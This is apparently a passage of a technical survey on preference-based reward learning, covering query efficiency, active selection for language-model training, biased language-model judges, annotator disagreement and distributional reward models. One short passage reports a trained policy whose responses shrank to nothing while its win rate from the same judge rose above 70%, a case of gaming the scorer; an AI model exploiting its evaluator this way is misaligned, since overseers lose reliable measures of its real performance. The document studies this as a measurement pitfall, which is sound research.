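- Performance at a fixed budget favours A at 20 queries (70 against 50) and B at 80 (95 against 76).
- The number of queries needed to reach a threshold favours A for a score of 70, which takes A 20 queries and B about 33. For a score of 80, B needs 40, and A never gets there.
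- The area under the curve, divided by the budget, is the average score along the way. Over 80 queries it is 67.8 for A and 65.6 for B, so A wins despite being behind from 40 queries on.
- The ratio of budgets at equal performance is the source of claims such as "ten times more efficient". At a score of 70, B needs 1.7 times as many queries as A. At 76, A needs 2.1 times as many as B.

The last ratio is large because A's curve has flattened, and its final point took 40 queries. A small difference in performance can therefore produce a very large ratio of query budgets. Reports of such a ratio should also give the score at which it holds, and preferably the whole curve.

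The curve also needs a point at zero queries. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took popular tasks in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and replaced every reward with zero or with the same constant. In one version of a hopping task, the constant led to a return of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward, so a preference-learning method could do well there without learning anything about preferences. In a maze task, however, the two replacements led to returns of about 31 and 35, compared with 135 for the true reward.

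Shin and colleagues kept five tasks on which trivial rewards clearly did worse. On four of them, choosing queries that several reward models disagreed on worked better than choosing at random. In the smaller of two mazes, for example, the agent reached 94% of the performance achieved with the true reward, against 78% with random queries. On the fifth task, merging traffic, random queries did better (110% against 89%). The figures are averages of only three runs.

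### How much one answer can reveal

Information theory sets a lower limit on the number of queries. Suppose w, the owner's dislike of a metre of wet floor, measured in minutes, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7. Identifying one of these eight values takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Each comparison has two possible answers and so provides at most 1 bit, which means the delivery robot needs at least three comparisons.

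Three questions are enough if the owner makes no mistakes, because each one halves the number of possible values of w. The robot first asks whether the owner would accept a detour of 3.5 minutes to avoid one metre of wet floor. An owner with w = 2 refuses, which leaves 0 to 3. The owner then accepts a detour of 1.5 minutes, which leaves 2 and 3. Finally, the owner refuses a detour of 2.5 minutes, which leaves 2. A robot that started at 0.5 minutes and worked upwards would need 4.4 questions on average.

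When the owner makes mistakes, the expected information from a query is

I = H(Y) − E[H(Y | w)],

where Y is the answer and H is its uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probabilities p and 1 − p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the uncertainty before asking, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew w. Shin and colleagues used this quantity as one of their rules for choosing queries.

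If 10% of answers are wrong at random, the second term is 0.47, so an answer carries at most 0.53 bits. Three bits then take at least 3 / 0.53 = 5.6 answers on average, whichever questions the robot asks. Asking the three questions once each would identify w only 73% of the time. If the robot repeats each question until two answers agree, it asks 6.5 questions on average and is right 92% of the time. This assumes that a repeated question gets an independent answer, which is not true of an owner who makes the same mistake each time because they cannot see the wet patch.

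With a Bradley-Terry teacher, the information from a question also depends on the size of the options. The first question above, one metre of wet floor against 3.5 minutes, provides 0.45 bits, because owners with w = 3 or 4 are nearly indifferent. Four metres against 14 minutes tests the same trade-off but provides 0.86 bits, because every difference in reward is four times as large. Real people may not answer more consistently when the options are larger, so a benchmark with a simulated teacher can make questions with large options look more useful than they are.

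A method may also not need to identify w exactly. In the second building of the opening example, the dry route is better whenever w is above 1.5, so one correct answer about whether w exceeds 1.5 guarantees zero regret there. A building with a different detour may need another answer. A method that learns only what one building requires can therefore look very efficient if it is tested only in that building.

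### Close comparisons and the number of labels

Most guarantees for active learning, in which the method chooses its own queries, are for the hardest problem of a given size. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) prove a guarantee that depends on the specific problem. They consider a fixed list of pairs, a Bradley-Terry teacher and a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner must predict the better option in every pair, with high probability.

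The main term in their bound is

ρ\* = min over λ of the max over pairs of [variance of the estimated reward gap / (true reward gap)²].

Here λ is the share of queries given to each pair, and the variance is that of an estimate made with this division of queries. The pair with the largest ratio determines the total number of queries. Halving the smallest reward gap can quadruple this number, since the learner has to determine whether the gap is positive or negative.

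Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound that matches this term, up to a factor that depends on the largest gap. The full upper bound contains logarithms and other terms, which depend mainly on the number of features and the largest gaps, so the method is close to optimal only when near-ties are the main difficulty.

Their simplest example has d pairs that each test a different feature. All the reward gaps are 1 except one, which is ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about d/ε² queries. Their greedy method needs about d + 1/ε², because it stops asking about a pair once the answer is clear. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 queries against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. At each step, the greedy method picks the pair with the largest value of

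(width of the confidence interval) − |estimated reward gap|,

where the width is measured from the centre of the interval to its end.

This goal amounts to perfect comparison accuracy, which is more than low regret requires. If two routes differ by 0.1 points, the owner loses 0.1 points when the robot picks the worse one. A robot that can tolerate a loss of 0.5 points could skip that pair and save most of its queries. People are also likely to find near-ties hard to judge, so their mistakes may not follow the Bradley-Terry model that the proof assumes.

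### Query-policy misalignment

A query can improve the reward model without improving the policy much. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, which arises when queries cover behaviour that the current policy rarely produces. For example, a delivery robot still learning to leave the loading bay gains little from a query about fifth-floor corridors.

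Hu and colleagues showed this with an agent that had to cross a square area as quickly as possible. They used PEBBLE, one of the two methods compared in B-Pref, which stores all past behaviour and picks clips from it. Whether PEBBLE picked clips at random or by disagreement between reward models, most showed behaviour outside the current policy's range. The agent learned much better when PEBBLE picked only from recent clips. In walking tasks, performance fell again when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole store.

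This may explain why several studies found complicated selection rules hardly better than random choice, although B-Pref found some benefit from choosing uncertain pairs. The remedy only requires a smaller store of clips. Hu and colleagues also train the policy more often on recent experience, where the reward model is most accurate.

A method that saves queries this way may generalise less well. McKinney and colleagues found that reward models trained mostly on clips of good running could fail to guide a new policy. A reward model that has learned only about the current policy's behaviour could have the same weakness. A benchmark should therefore freeze the reward model and use it to train a new policy from scratch before counting the saving in queries.

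### Starting from other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of queries by first training the reward model on other tasks. This training is meant to find initial settings from which the model can adapt to a new task with only a few answers. After each round of answers, the method resets the model to those settings and adapts it again using all the answers so far.

They trained the method on 10 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening and closing things, and tested it on six new ones. Its success rate was near 100% on almost all of the new tasks, using a twentieth of the largest number of queries in earlier PEBBLE experiments. PEBBLE itself did not learn a useful policy with so few queries. On three of the tasks, halving the number of queries made almost no difference.

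These answers came from the true reward. When a person answered, queries chosen for disagreement between reward models often showed two clips that looked identical but differed slightly in, for example, joint positions. Such a query is useless if the teacher can't see the difference, even though it may be very informative to a teacher that can measure it. Hejna and Sadigh responded by allowing skips and choosing more queries at random. In the robot-arm tasks, the person skipped fewer queries and made fewer mistakes with Hejna and Sadigh's method than with PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that the pretrained reward led the robot to interact with objects sooner, which made the clips easier to tell apart.

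The main human experiment had only one participant, who was already familiar with the tasks. Four people taught a simpler reaching task, with 48 answers per policy. The method performed reasonably well as long as at least about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

Pretraining can also hinder learning. The robot could close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made progress this way using human answers. The pretrained reward instead favoured grasping the handle first. A new task that differs even more from the pretraining tasks could be faster to learn from scratch.

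### Three studies from 2026

Three recent studies of language models reach very different conclusions about how much a better choice of queries can save.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest gain. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on answers from a simulated teacher, a larger reward model trained on human feedback. Their baseline, offline RLHF, collects all comparisons on responses from the starting model before training the reward model and policy. Their method updates both after every 64 answers. For each prompt, it draws 16 responses from the current policy and uses 100 versions of the reward model to predict the outcome of comparing each pair. The teacher then compares the pair whose predictions vary most.

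Asghari and colleagues' method matched offline RLHF using fewer than 20,000 answers instead of 200,000. Part of the improvement came from a small positive constant that they added to every training signal. Without it, performance eventually collapsed unless they slowed the learning down.

They also predict that their method with 1 million answers would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

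win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^−b,

fitted separately to each method, where n is the number of answers. If two such curves have different exponents b, the ratio of budgets at equal performance keeps growing with n. The figures of 20,000 against 200,000 and 1 million against 1 billion imply that the new method's exponent is about 2.2 times the baseline's. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at 1 million answers would be about 230-fold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the billion-answer figure lies 5,000 times beyond its range.

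Melikidze and colleagues report a smaller gain, measured on standard tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on the pairs each method selected. With their two new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 pairs chosen at random, so they claim to need only one-sixth of the data. Both methods use a reward model to find a response that is probably good and one that is probably bad. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in percentage points, when the researchers used all the pairs.

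| Selection method | Responses scored per prompt | DPO policy, four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| MaxMin (best and worst of 30) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen (large model over small) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DeltaQwen gave the best DPO policy without using any scores from the judge, but by far the worst reward model. It also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third instead of five-sixths.

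In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from active selection. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses to compare. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then takes the pairs from these with the largest difference in implicit reward, the reward that the DPO formula assigns to each response.

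Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 model as the judge. With the standard GPT-5 as the judge, for instance, the policy beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. One cycle of querying and updating took 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection.

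### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Asghari and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | 16 from the current policy | 30 from different models | Several from the current policy |
| Main baseline | Offline RLHF | Random pairs from the same 30 | Random pairs from the current policy |
| Policy updated while collecting answers | Only in the new method | No | In both methods |
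| Source of the answers | One simulated teacher | One language-model judge | Several judges, tested separately |
| Performance metric | Win rate according to the same teacher | Standard tests | Win rate according to a judge, and standard tests |

The choice of baseline probably explains much of the gap between the first and third studies. The tenfold gain combines the effects of frequent updates and selected queries. Oh and colleagues updated both of their methods frequently, so their comparison isolates the effect of selection. The closest equivalent to their baseline in Asghari and colleagues' experiment is the online method with random pairs, which also did much better than offline RLHF. Adding selection improved it further, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold gain.

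The candidate pool affects how much selection can improve on random pairs. Thirty models of very different sizes produce responses of very different quality, but a random pair often contains two similar ones. Responses from a single policy vary less. Oh and colleagues suggest that almost any pair from the current policy is useful for training it, which leaves little for selection to improve. This can't be the full explanation, since Asghari and colleagues also drew all their candidates from one policy.

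The best way to choose queries may also depend on how the answers are used. InfoMax picks the pair with the most uncertain outcome, much as the method of Asghari and colleagues does, but it was worse than random selection for DPO. It was slightly better than random for training a reward model, though the difference was within the margin of error. The reason may be that an uncertain comparison can correct a reward model, which then scores many other responses, while DPO learns directly from the two responses in the pair and so benefits more from a clear contrast between good and bad. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it directly.

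A win rate can hide a failure if the judge that supplies the answers also scores the policy. In one run by Oh and colleagues, a policy's responses shrank until all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. Asghari and colleagues also used the same simulated teacher for training and scoring. Their teacher is much larger than the policy, which may make it harder to exploit, but ruling out exploitation would require an independent judge. The standard tests that Melikidze and colleagues used are less vulnerable to this problem.

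Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of active selection. On the harmlessness data, some policies collapsed after random selection but not after active selection. With a weak reward model as the judge, for example, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 12.4 and 11.5 points on standard tests after random selection, but less than 1 point each after active selection. On another dataset, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points after active selection and gained 1.1 after random selection. Oh and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so a single collapse can decide such a comparison, and they tested only one active method.

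Whether a 20-fold increase in computing time is worthwhile depends on the price of an answer. Suppose a person earns $30 an hour and takes ten seconds per answer, while a graphics processor costs $3 an hour. The extra 172 seconds of computing then cost 14 cents and each human answer costs 8 cents, so selection would pay for itself if it saved two answers per cycle. It might never do so if a cheap language model gives the answers.

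### Active learning with biased judges

Replacing people with language-model judges makes answers cheaper, but selecting which queries to ask can then increase the effect of the judges' biases. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how this happens even if a judge seems unbiased on average.

Suppose a judge evaluates the delivery robot's routes from video. In bright corridors the judge chooses the wet route 10 percentage points too often, and in dim corridors 10 points too rarely. If half the queries come from each kind of corridor, the errors cancel in the estimate of w. But if the selection rule takes 80% of its queries from bright corridors, the average error is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour of wet routes, and the robot learns a value of w that is too low. Checking the judge on a random sample beforehand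 would not reveal the problem.

Du and colleagues estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together. The judge's bias could explain the answers to some comparisons as well as the reward could, so these comparisons are less informative about the reward than they seem. Their method, NAOD, subtracts this ambiguous information when it calculates a comparison's value, and gives more weight to errors that would change the policy. They tested it on archived votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, using 32 to 512 human answers and 256 to 1,024 judge answers. Because the true reward is unknown, they calculated regret against a reward fitted to a separate set of human votes.

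| Selection method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Most uncertain pairs (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Same as NAOD, without the adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than that of the matched method without the adjustment. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than random selection and even worse than collecting no new answers. Accuracies differed by at most about 1.2 points, while the highest regret was nearly seven times the lowest, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of the difference between the methods.

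The adjustment requires a good description of the judge's bias, which also has to be learned from data. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers, the unadjusted method did better than NAOD when there was little earlier data about the bias. The two methods did about equally well with roughly 960 earlier examples, and NAOD did better with twice as many.

### Costs outside the query count

Each of these studies used data or feedback that its main efficiency figure leaves out.

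| Study | Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | Queries on the new task | 1.5 million artificial answers for pretraining |
| Du and colleagues | Up to 512 human and 1,024 judge answers | 8,575 earlier comparisons used to describe the judges, and 128 to set a starting point |
| Asghari and colleagues | One answer per training prompt | Answers used while developing and tuning the methods |
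| Melikidze and colleagues | Selected pairs | 30 generated responses per prompt, and tuning |

The pretraining figure of 1.5 million answers comes from 10 tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 answers per variation. A program generated these answers from known rewards, so they took almost no effort to produce. If people had to supply them, pretraining would reduce the total number of answers needed only over many tasks. For example, if each new task would otherwise need 25,000 answers and pretraining saves 95% of them (23,750), it would take 64 new tasks to save the 1.5 million answers used in pretraining. A benchmark can leave pretraining data out of the query count if every method may use it, but should otherwise report it separately.

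Queries used for tuning are easier to overlook. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings of the delivery robot's learning method with 50 queries each, calculates the regret of each in the simulator and reports the best. The published figure is 50 queries, but the developer used 1,000 and also consulted the intended reward 20 times, which would be impossible with a real owner. Designers can prevent this by requiring developers to tune on one set of buildings and simulated owners, then fix the settings before testing on another set.

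A developer who doesn't have the intended reward has to choose between settings using held-out comparisons, which people must also answer. An accuracy of 80% measured on 400 comparisons has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is barely enough precision to distinguish settings whose accuracies differ by about 5 points. Choosing the settings would then take eight times as many answers as the robot needs for learning.

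## Ambiguity, noise and disagreement in preference answers

Suppose 100 people who work in the delivery robot's building compare two routes. The dry route takes 8.6 minutes, and the wet one takes 5 minutes and crosses 2 metres of wet floor. Sixty people choose the dry route and 40 choose the wet one. Any of four situations could produce this split:

- Slips: everyone firmly prefers the dry route, but the buttons are so confusing that people press the wrong one 40% of the time.
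- Near-equal options: everyone has w = 2, so the dry route is better by only 0.4 points, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that each person picks it 60% of the time.
- An unclear criterion: the question is "Which route is better?", and 60 people take this to mean better for the floors while 40 take it to mean faster.
- Different wishes: 60 people have w = 5, 40 have w = 0.5, and everyone answers correctly.

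Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the answers gives the same reward gap in every case, log(60/40) ≈ 0.41. With the weight on minutes fixed at 1, this gap implies w ≈ 2. That estimate is correct if the options are nearly equal, but if people want different things, nobody in the building has w = 2.

### Measurements that separate the causes

Two people picked at random give opposite answers 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, whatever the cause. The table shows the results expected from further measurements.

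| Cause | Same person asked twice | Tie allowed | Criterion stated | Answers linked to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Answer changes 48% of the time | Few ties | Still 60-40 | No pattern |
| Near-equal options | Answer changes 48% of the time | Many ties | Still 60-40 | No pattern |
| Unclear criterion | Same answer | Few ties | Split disappears | Same people favour quick routes elsewhere |
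| Different wishes | Same answer | Few ties | Still 60-40 | Same people favour quick routes elsewhere |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the overall split. With 60-40 answers, up to 80% of people could have no preference and be tossing a coin. Repeated queries and a tie option supply the missing information. If D is the probability that two answers contradict each other, then

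persistent disagreement = 2 × (D between people − D within one person).

For the two routes, the formula gives 0 if people contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, and 0.96 if they never change their answer. It assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their stable preference. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, disagreement will look more persistent than it is.

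Measuring this for a single query can take many answers. Saravanan and colleagues guarantee that about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single answers are enough to classify one query with 95% confidence when its true values are 0.1 away from the thresholds. Their simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs and 512 single answers per query. A benchmark with real people would do better to average over many similar queries.

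Changing the options also helps to tell these explanations apart. If the detour shrinks from 3.6 minutes to 1.5, people with w = 2 will choose the dry route 92% of the time. If the 60-40 split comes from confusing buttons or the two groups above, it will stay the same.

Disagreement caused by an unclear criterion can easily be mistaken for a difference in what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the query won't reveal the misunderstanding. Researchers have to state the criterion more precisely or ask annotators how they understood it.

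### How consistent people are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

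Disagreement at this level limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach. If each answer independently matches a fixed preference with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 74% then implies p ≈ 85%, so even a perfect model would score about 85% on the strong preferences. The paper's reward model reached 72.8% on them, about 12 points below this limit.

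In other tasks, people answer consistently but disagree with one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were. Their ratings hardly changed when they saw a pair again in reverse order, yet agreement between people was only 0.37 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher for similarity of form (0.61) than of meaning (0.33). The study measured similarity ratings rather than preferences, but it shows that low agreement between people needn't come from careless answers.

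Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some answers express no preference. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, their ratings of two equivalent prompts with different wording differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and raised the average harm rating.

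That doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which may partly explain why the consistent raters were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

### Hidden context

Most preference datasets record neither repeated answers nor how people understood the question. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who answered, which criterion they used or what caused a mistake.

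A Bradley-Terry model provably ranks options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data covering all pairs equally and a model that can represent any reward function.

Borda count ignores much of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes the response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. Users would gain 3.2 points on average, but the chatbot learns to leave the information out. If the minority gained only 1 point each, users would lose 0.6 points on average, yet error-free answers would be the same, so no learning method could distinguish the two cases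 using only the comparisons.

The ranking can also depend on the mix of options in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. A benchmark for divided populations therefore has to hold both the people and the mix of options fixed.

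Distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the mean-and-variance version, option A has a normal distribution with mean μ(A) and standard deviation σ(A), and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60-40 split fits a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. The model has to use comparisons with other options to decide between them.

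Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in reward that the visible text explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they pooled the two without marking which criterion each annotator had used. A drop in r² can therefore be a sign of mixed criteria, although annotators' mistakes or differing preferences would also lower it.

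The learned ranges also helped in choosing responses cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that divides rewards into categories did so 32.1% of the time when it scored responses by their average predicted reward, but 13.4% when it scored them by the bottom 1% of the predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

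### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the datasets MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

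They then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely reasons. A pair could have more than one reason, and the table shows the main ones.

| Subject of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Interpretation of an underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
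| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than annotation mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the annotators the same question twice, and some might have reversed their answers a day later. Two responses may also differ in length even if nobody chose between them for that reason.

The reward models tested did not detect the disagreement. In the next table, detection is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

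| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all answers | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

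Training on every answer instead of the majority label did not help the Bradley-Terry model. The new method also learns from ties and from how strong each preference was. It matched the standard model's accuracy and was better at finding divisive pairs, though still far from reliable.

Language-model judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner about as often for diverging pairs (73.8%) as for pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). When people were divided over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge favoured complying in 68% of cases and refusing in 18%. A chatbot that consistently refused such requests would therefore lose points for doing so.

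Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. A benchmark for ambiguity needs to keep them and change the score.

### Scoring against the distribution of answers

In the opening example, 60% of people choose the dry route. A reward model that predicts 60% and one that predicts 99% both score 100% for accuracy against the majority label, although the second greatly overestimates the share. A method that reproduces the split by answering "dry" 60% of the time scores only 60%, and one that reports a divided population scores zero.

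Log loss and the Brier score both use p, the predicted probability that the person chooses the dry route. For each answer, if the person chose the dry route, log loss is −log p and the Brier score is (1 − p)². Otherwise, log loss is −log(1 − p) and the Brier score is p². Lower is better for both.

| Score | Predicts 60% | Predicts 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, majority label only | 0.51 | 0.01 |
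| Log loss, all 100 answers | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Brier score, majority label only | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score, all 100 answers | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The overconfident model does better on both scores when they are computed against the majority label, but the correct model does better when they are computed against all the answers. Even a correct prediction can't then get a Brier score below 0.24 here, because the answers vary.

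Some researchers remove this minimum by taking the squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. With few annotators, the observed share is unreliable. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows that this adds a constant to every method's expected error. With four annotators and a true split of 60-40, the constant is 0.24 / 4 = 0.06. It doesn't affect comparisons between methods on the same data, but it makes errors hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of annotators.

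A model is calibrated if the outcomes it predicts with 60% probability happen 60% of the time. Suppose 90% of people choose the dry route in half the queries and 30% do in the other half. A model that predicts 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't show which queries favour the dry route, and each has a squared error of 0.09 relative to the true share. Benchmarks should therefore report calibration alongside log loss or the Brier score, not in place of them.

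If people can report ties, methods should be able to predict them. One simple rule gives 1 point if the prediction matches a person's answer, half a point if only one of them is a tie, and nothing if they are opposite choices. Suppose 30% choose the dry route, 20% choose the wet one and 50% call it a tie. Predicting "dry" scores 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points on average, while predicting "tie" scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Under this rule, "tie" is the better prediction whenever each route gets less than half of the answers. In the original 60-40 split, "dry" still scores higher, with 0.6 against 0.5.

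Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever group a model predicts least well. Suppose the group of 60 and the group of 40 disagree on 30 of 100 test queries. A model that always sides with the larger group is right 100% of the time for that group and 70% for the other, so its average over people is 88% and its worst-group accuracy is 70%. Tossing a coin on the 30 disputed queries gives 85% for both groups, which raises worst-group accuracy but lowers the average, so it's best to report both.

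Predicting only the average and spread of people's ratings can also miss separate clusters, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) often found in repeated ratings of the same response. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, a normal distribution centred on 3 predicts mostly ratings that nobody gave. The paper therefore scores reward models by the distance between their predicted distribution and the human one.

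All of these scores need several answers per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have them: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. But the answers in PersonalLLM come from models' scores, so matching them provides little evidence about human disagreement.

### Choosing queries people can answer

When options are nearly equal, people often can't give a useful answer. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns to avoid such queries when choosing pairs of recorded robot clips. It represents each clip as a point and trains the representation to place clips people could tell apart far from each other and pairs they skipped close together. The training also places preferred clips near other preferred ones. CLARIFY then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and among these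 picks the ones on which several reward models disagree most.

Mu and colleagues first used a simulated teacher that skipped a pair if the two clips' rewards differed by less than half the average clip's reward. B-Pref's Skip teacher instead skips a pair when both clips are bad. The table compares CLARIFY with OPRL, Shin and colleagues' method, which chooses queries by disagreement alone. Results are returns for walking and success rates for the other tasks.

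| Task | Answerable queries, CLARIFY | Answerable queries, OPRL | Result, CLARIFY | Result, OPRL | Result, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% | 77.5% | 57.3% | 76.5% |
| Hammering | 63% | 13% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 72.0% |
| Sweeping | 69% | 26% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 79.4% |
| Walking | 47% | 16% | 796 | 646 | 830 |

CLARIFY had the best average result of the six preference-learning methods on each of the nine tasks tested. With a teacher that skipped even more pairs, it was best on eight.

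In the human test, people gave 100 answers per run on the walking task, with three runs per method. The robot's average return was 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. People could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries and 53% of OPRL's. This gap is much smaller than with the simulated teacher and is not clear after three runs. The gap in accuracy was larger, with 87% of answers agreeing with the true reward for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL. Avoiding close pairs may therefore help people mainly by preventing wrong answers. In a separate test, people skipped more pairs and made more mistakes when the returns were closer, which supports the simulated teacher's general behaviour.

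When Mu and colleagues chose pairs to query purely by how likely a clear answer was, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweeping, probably because the queries became too similar.

CLARIFY also treats the two clips in every skipped query as similar. If the owner skips a query because it is unclear what "better" means, the robot learns to avoid the comparisons that would reveal the misunderstanding. A benchmark could check for this by recording the reason for each skip.

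### One reward or several

Researchers disagree about whether a system should learn a single reward at all when people want different things.

Shirali and colleagues defend using a single reward, provided it is the average of people's rewards, because a system often doesn't know who it is serving and truth or safety may matter more than individual taste. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average ranks the options the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of each person's reward. Adding 10 points to all of one person's rewards doesn't affect the ranking by average, but it can change who counts as worst off, so the data don't determine which option maximises the lowest reward.

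Standard training doesn't find this average, and anonymous answers don't contain enough information to learn it. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, even though their average reward is the lowest. A second answer from each person allows an approximate correction. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), which also measures methods by average utility, finds that this approach has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF.

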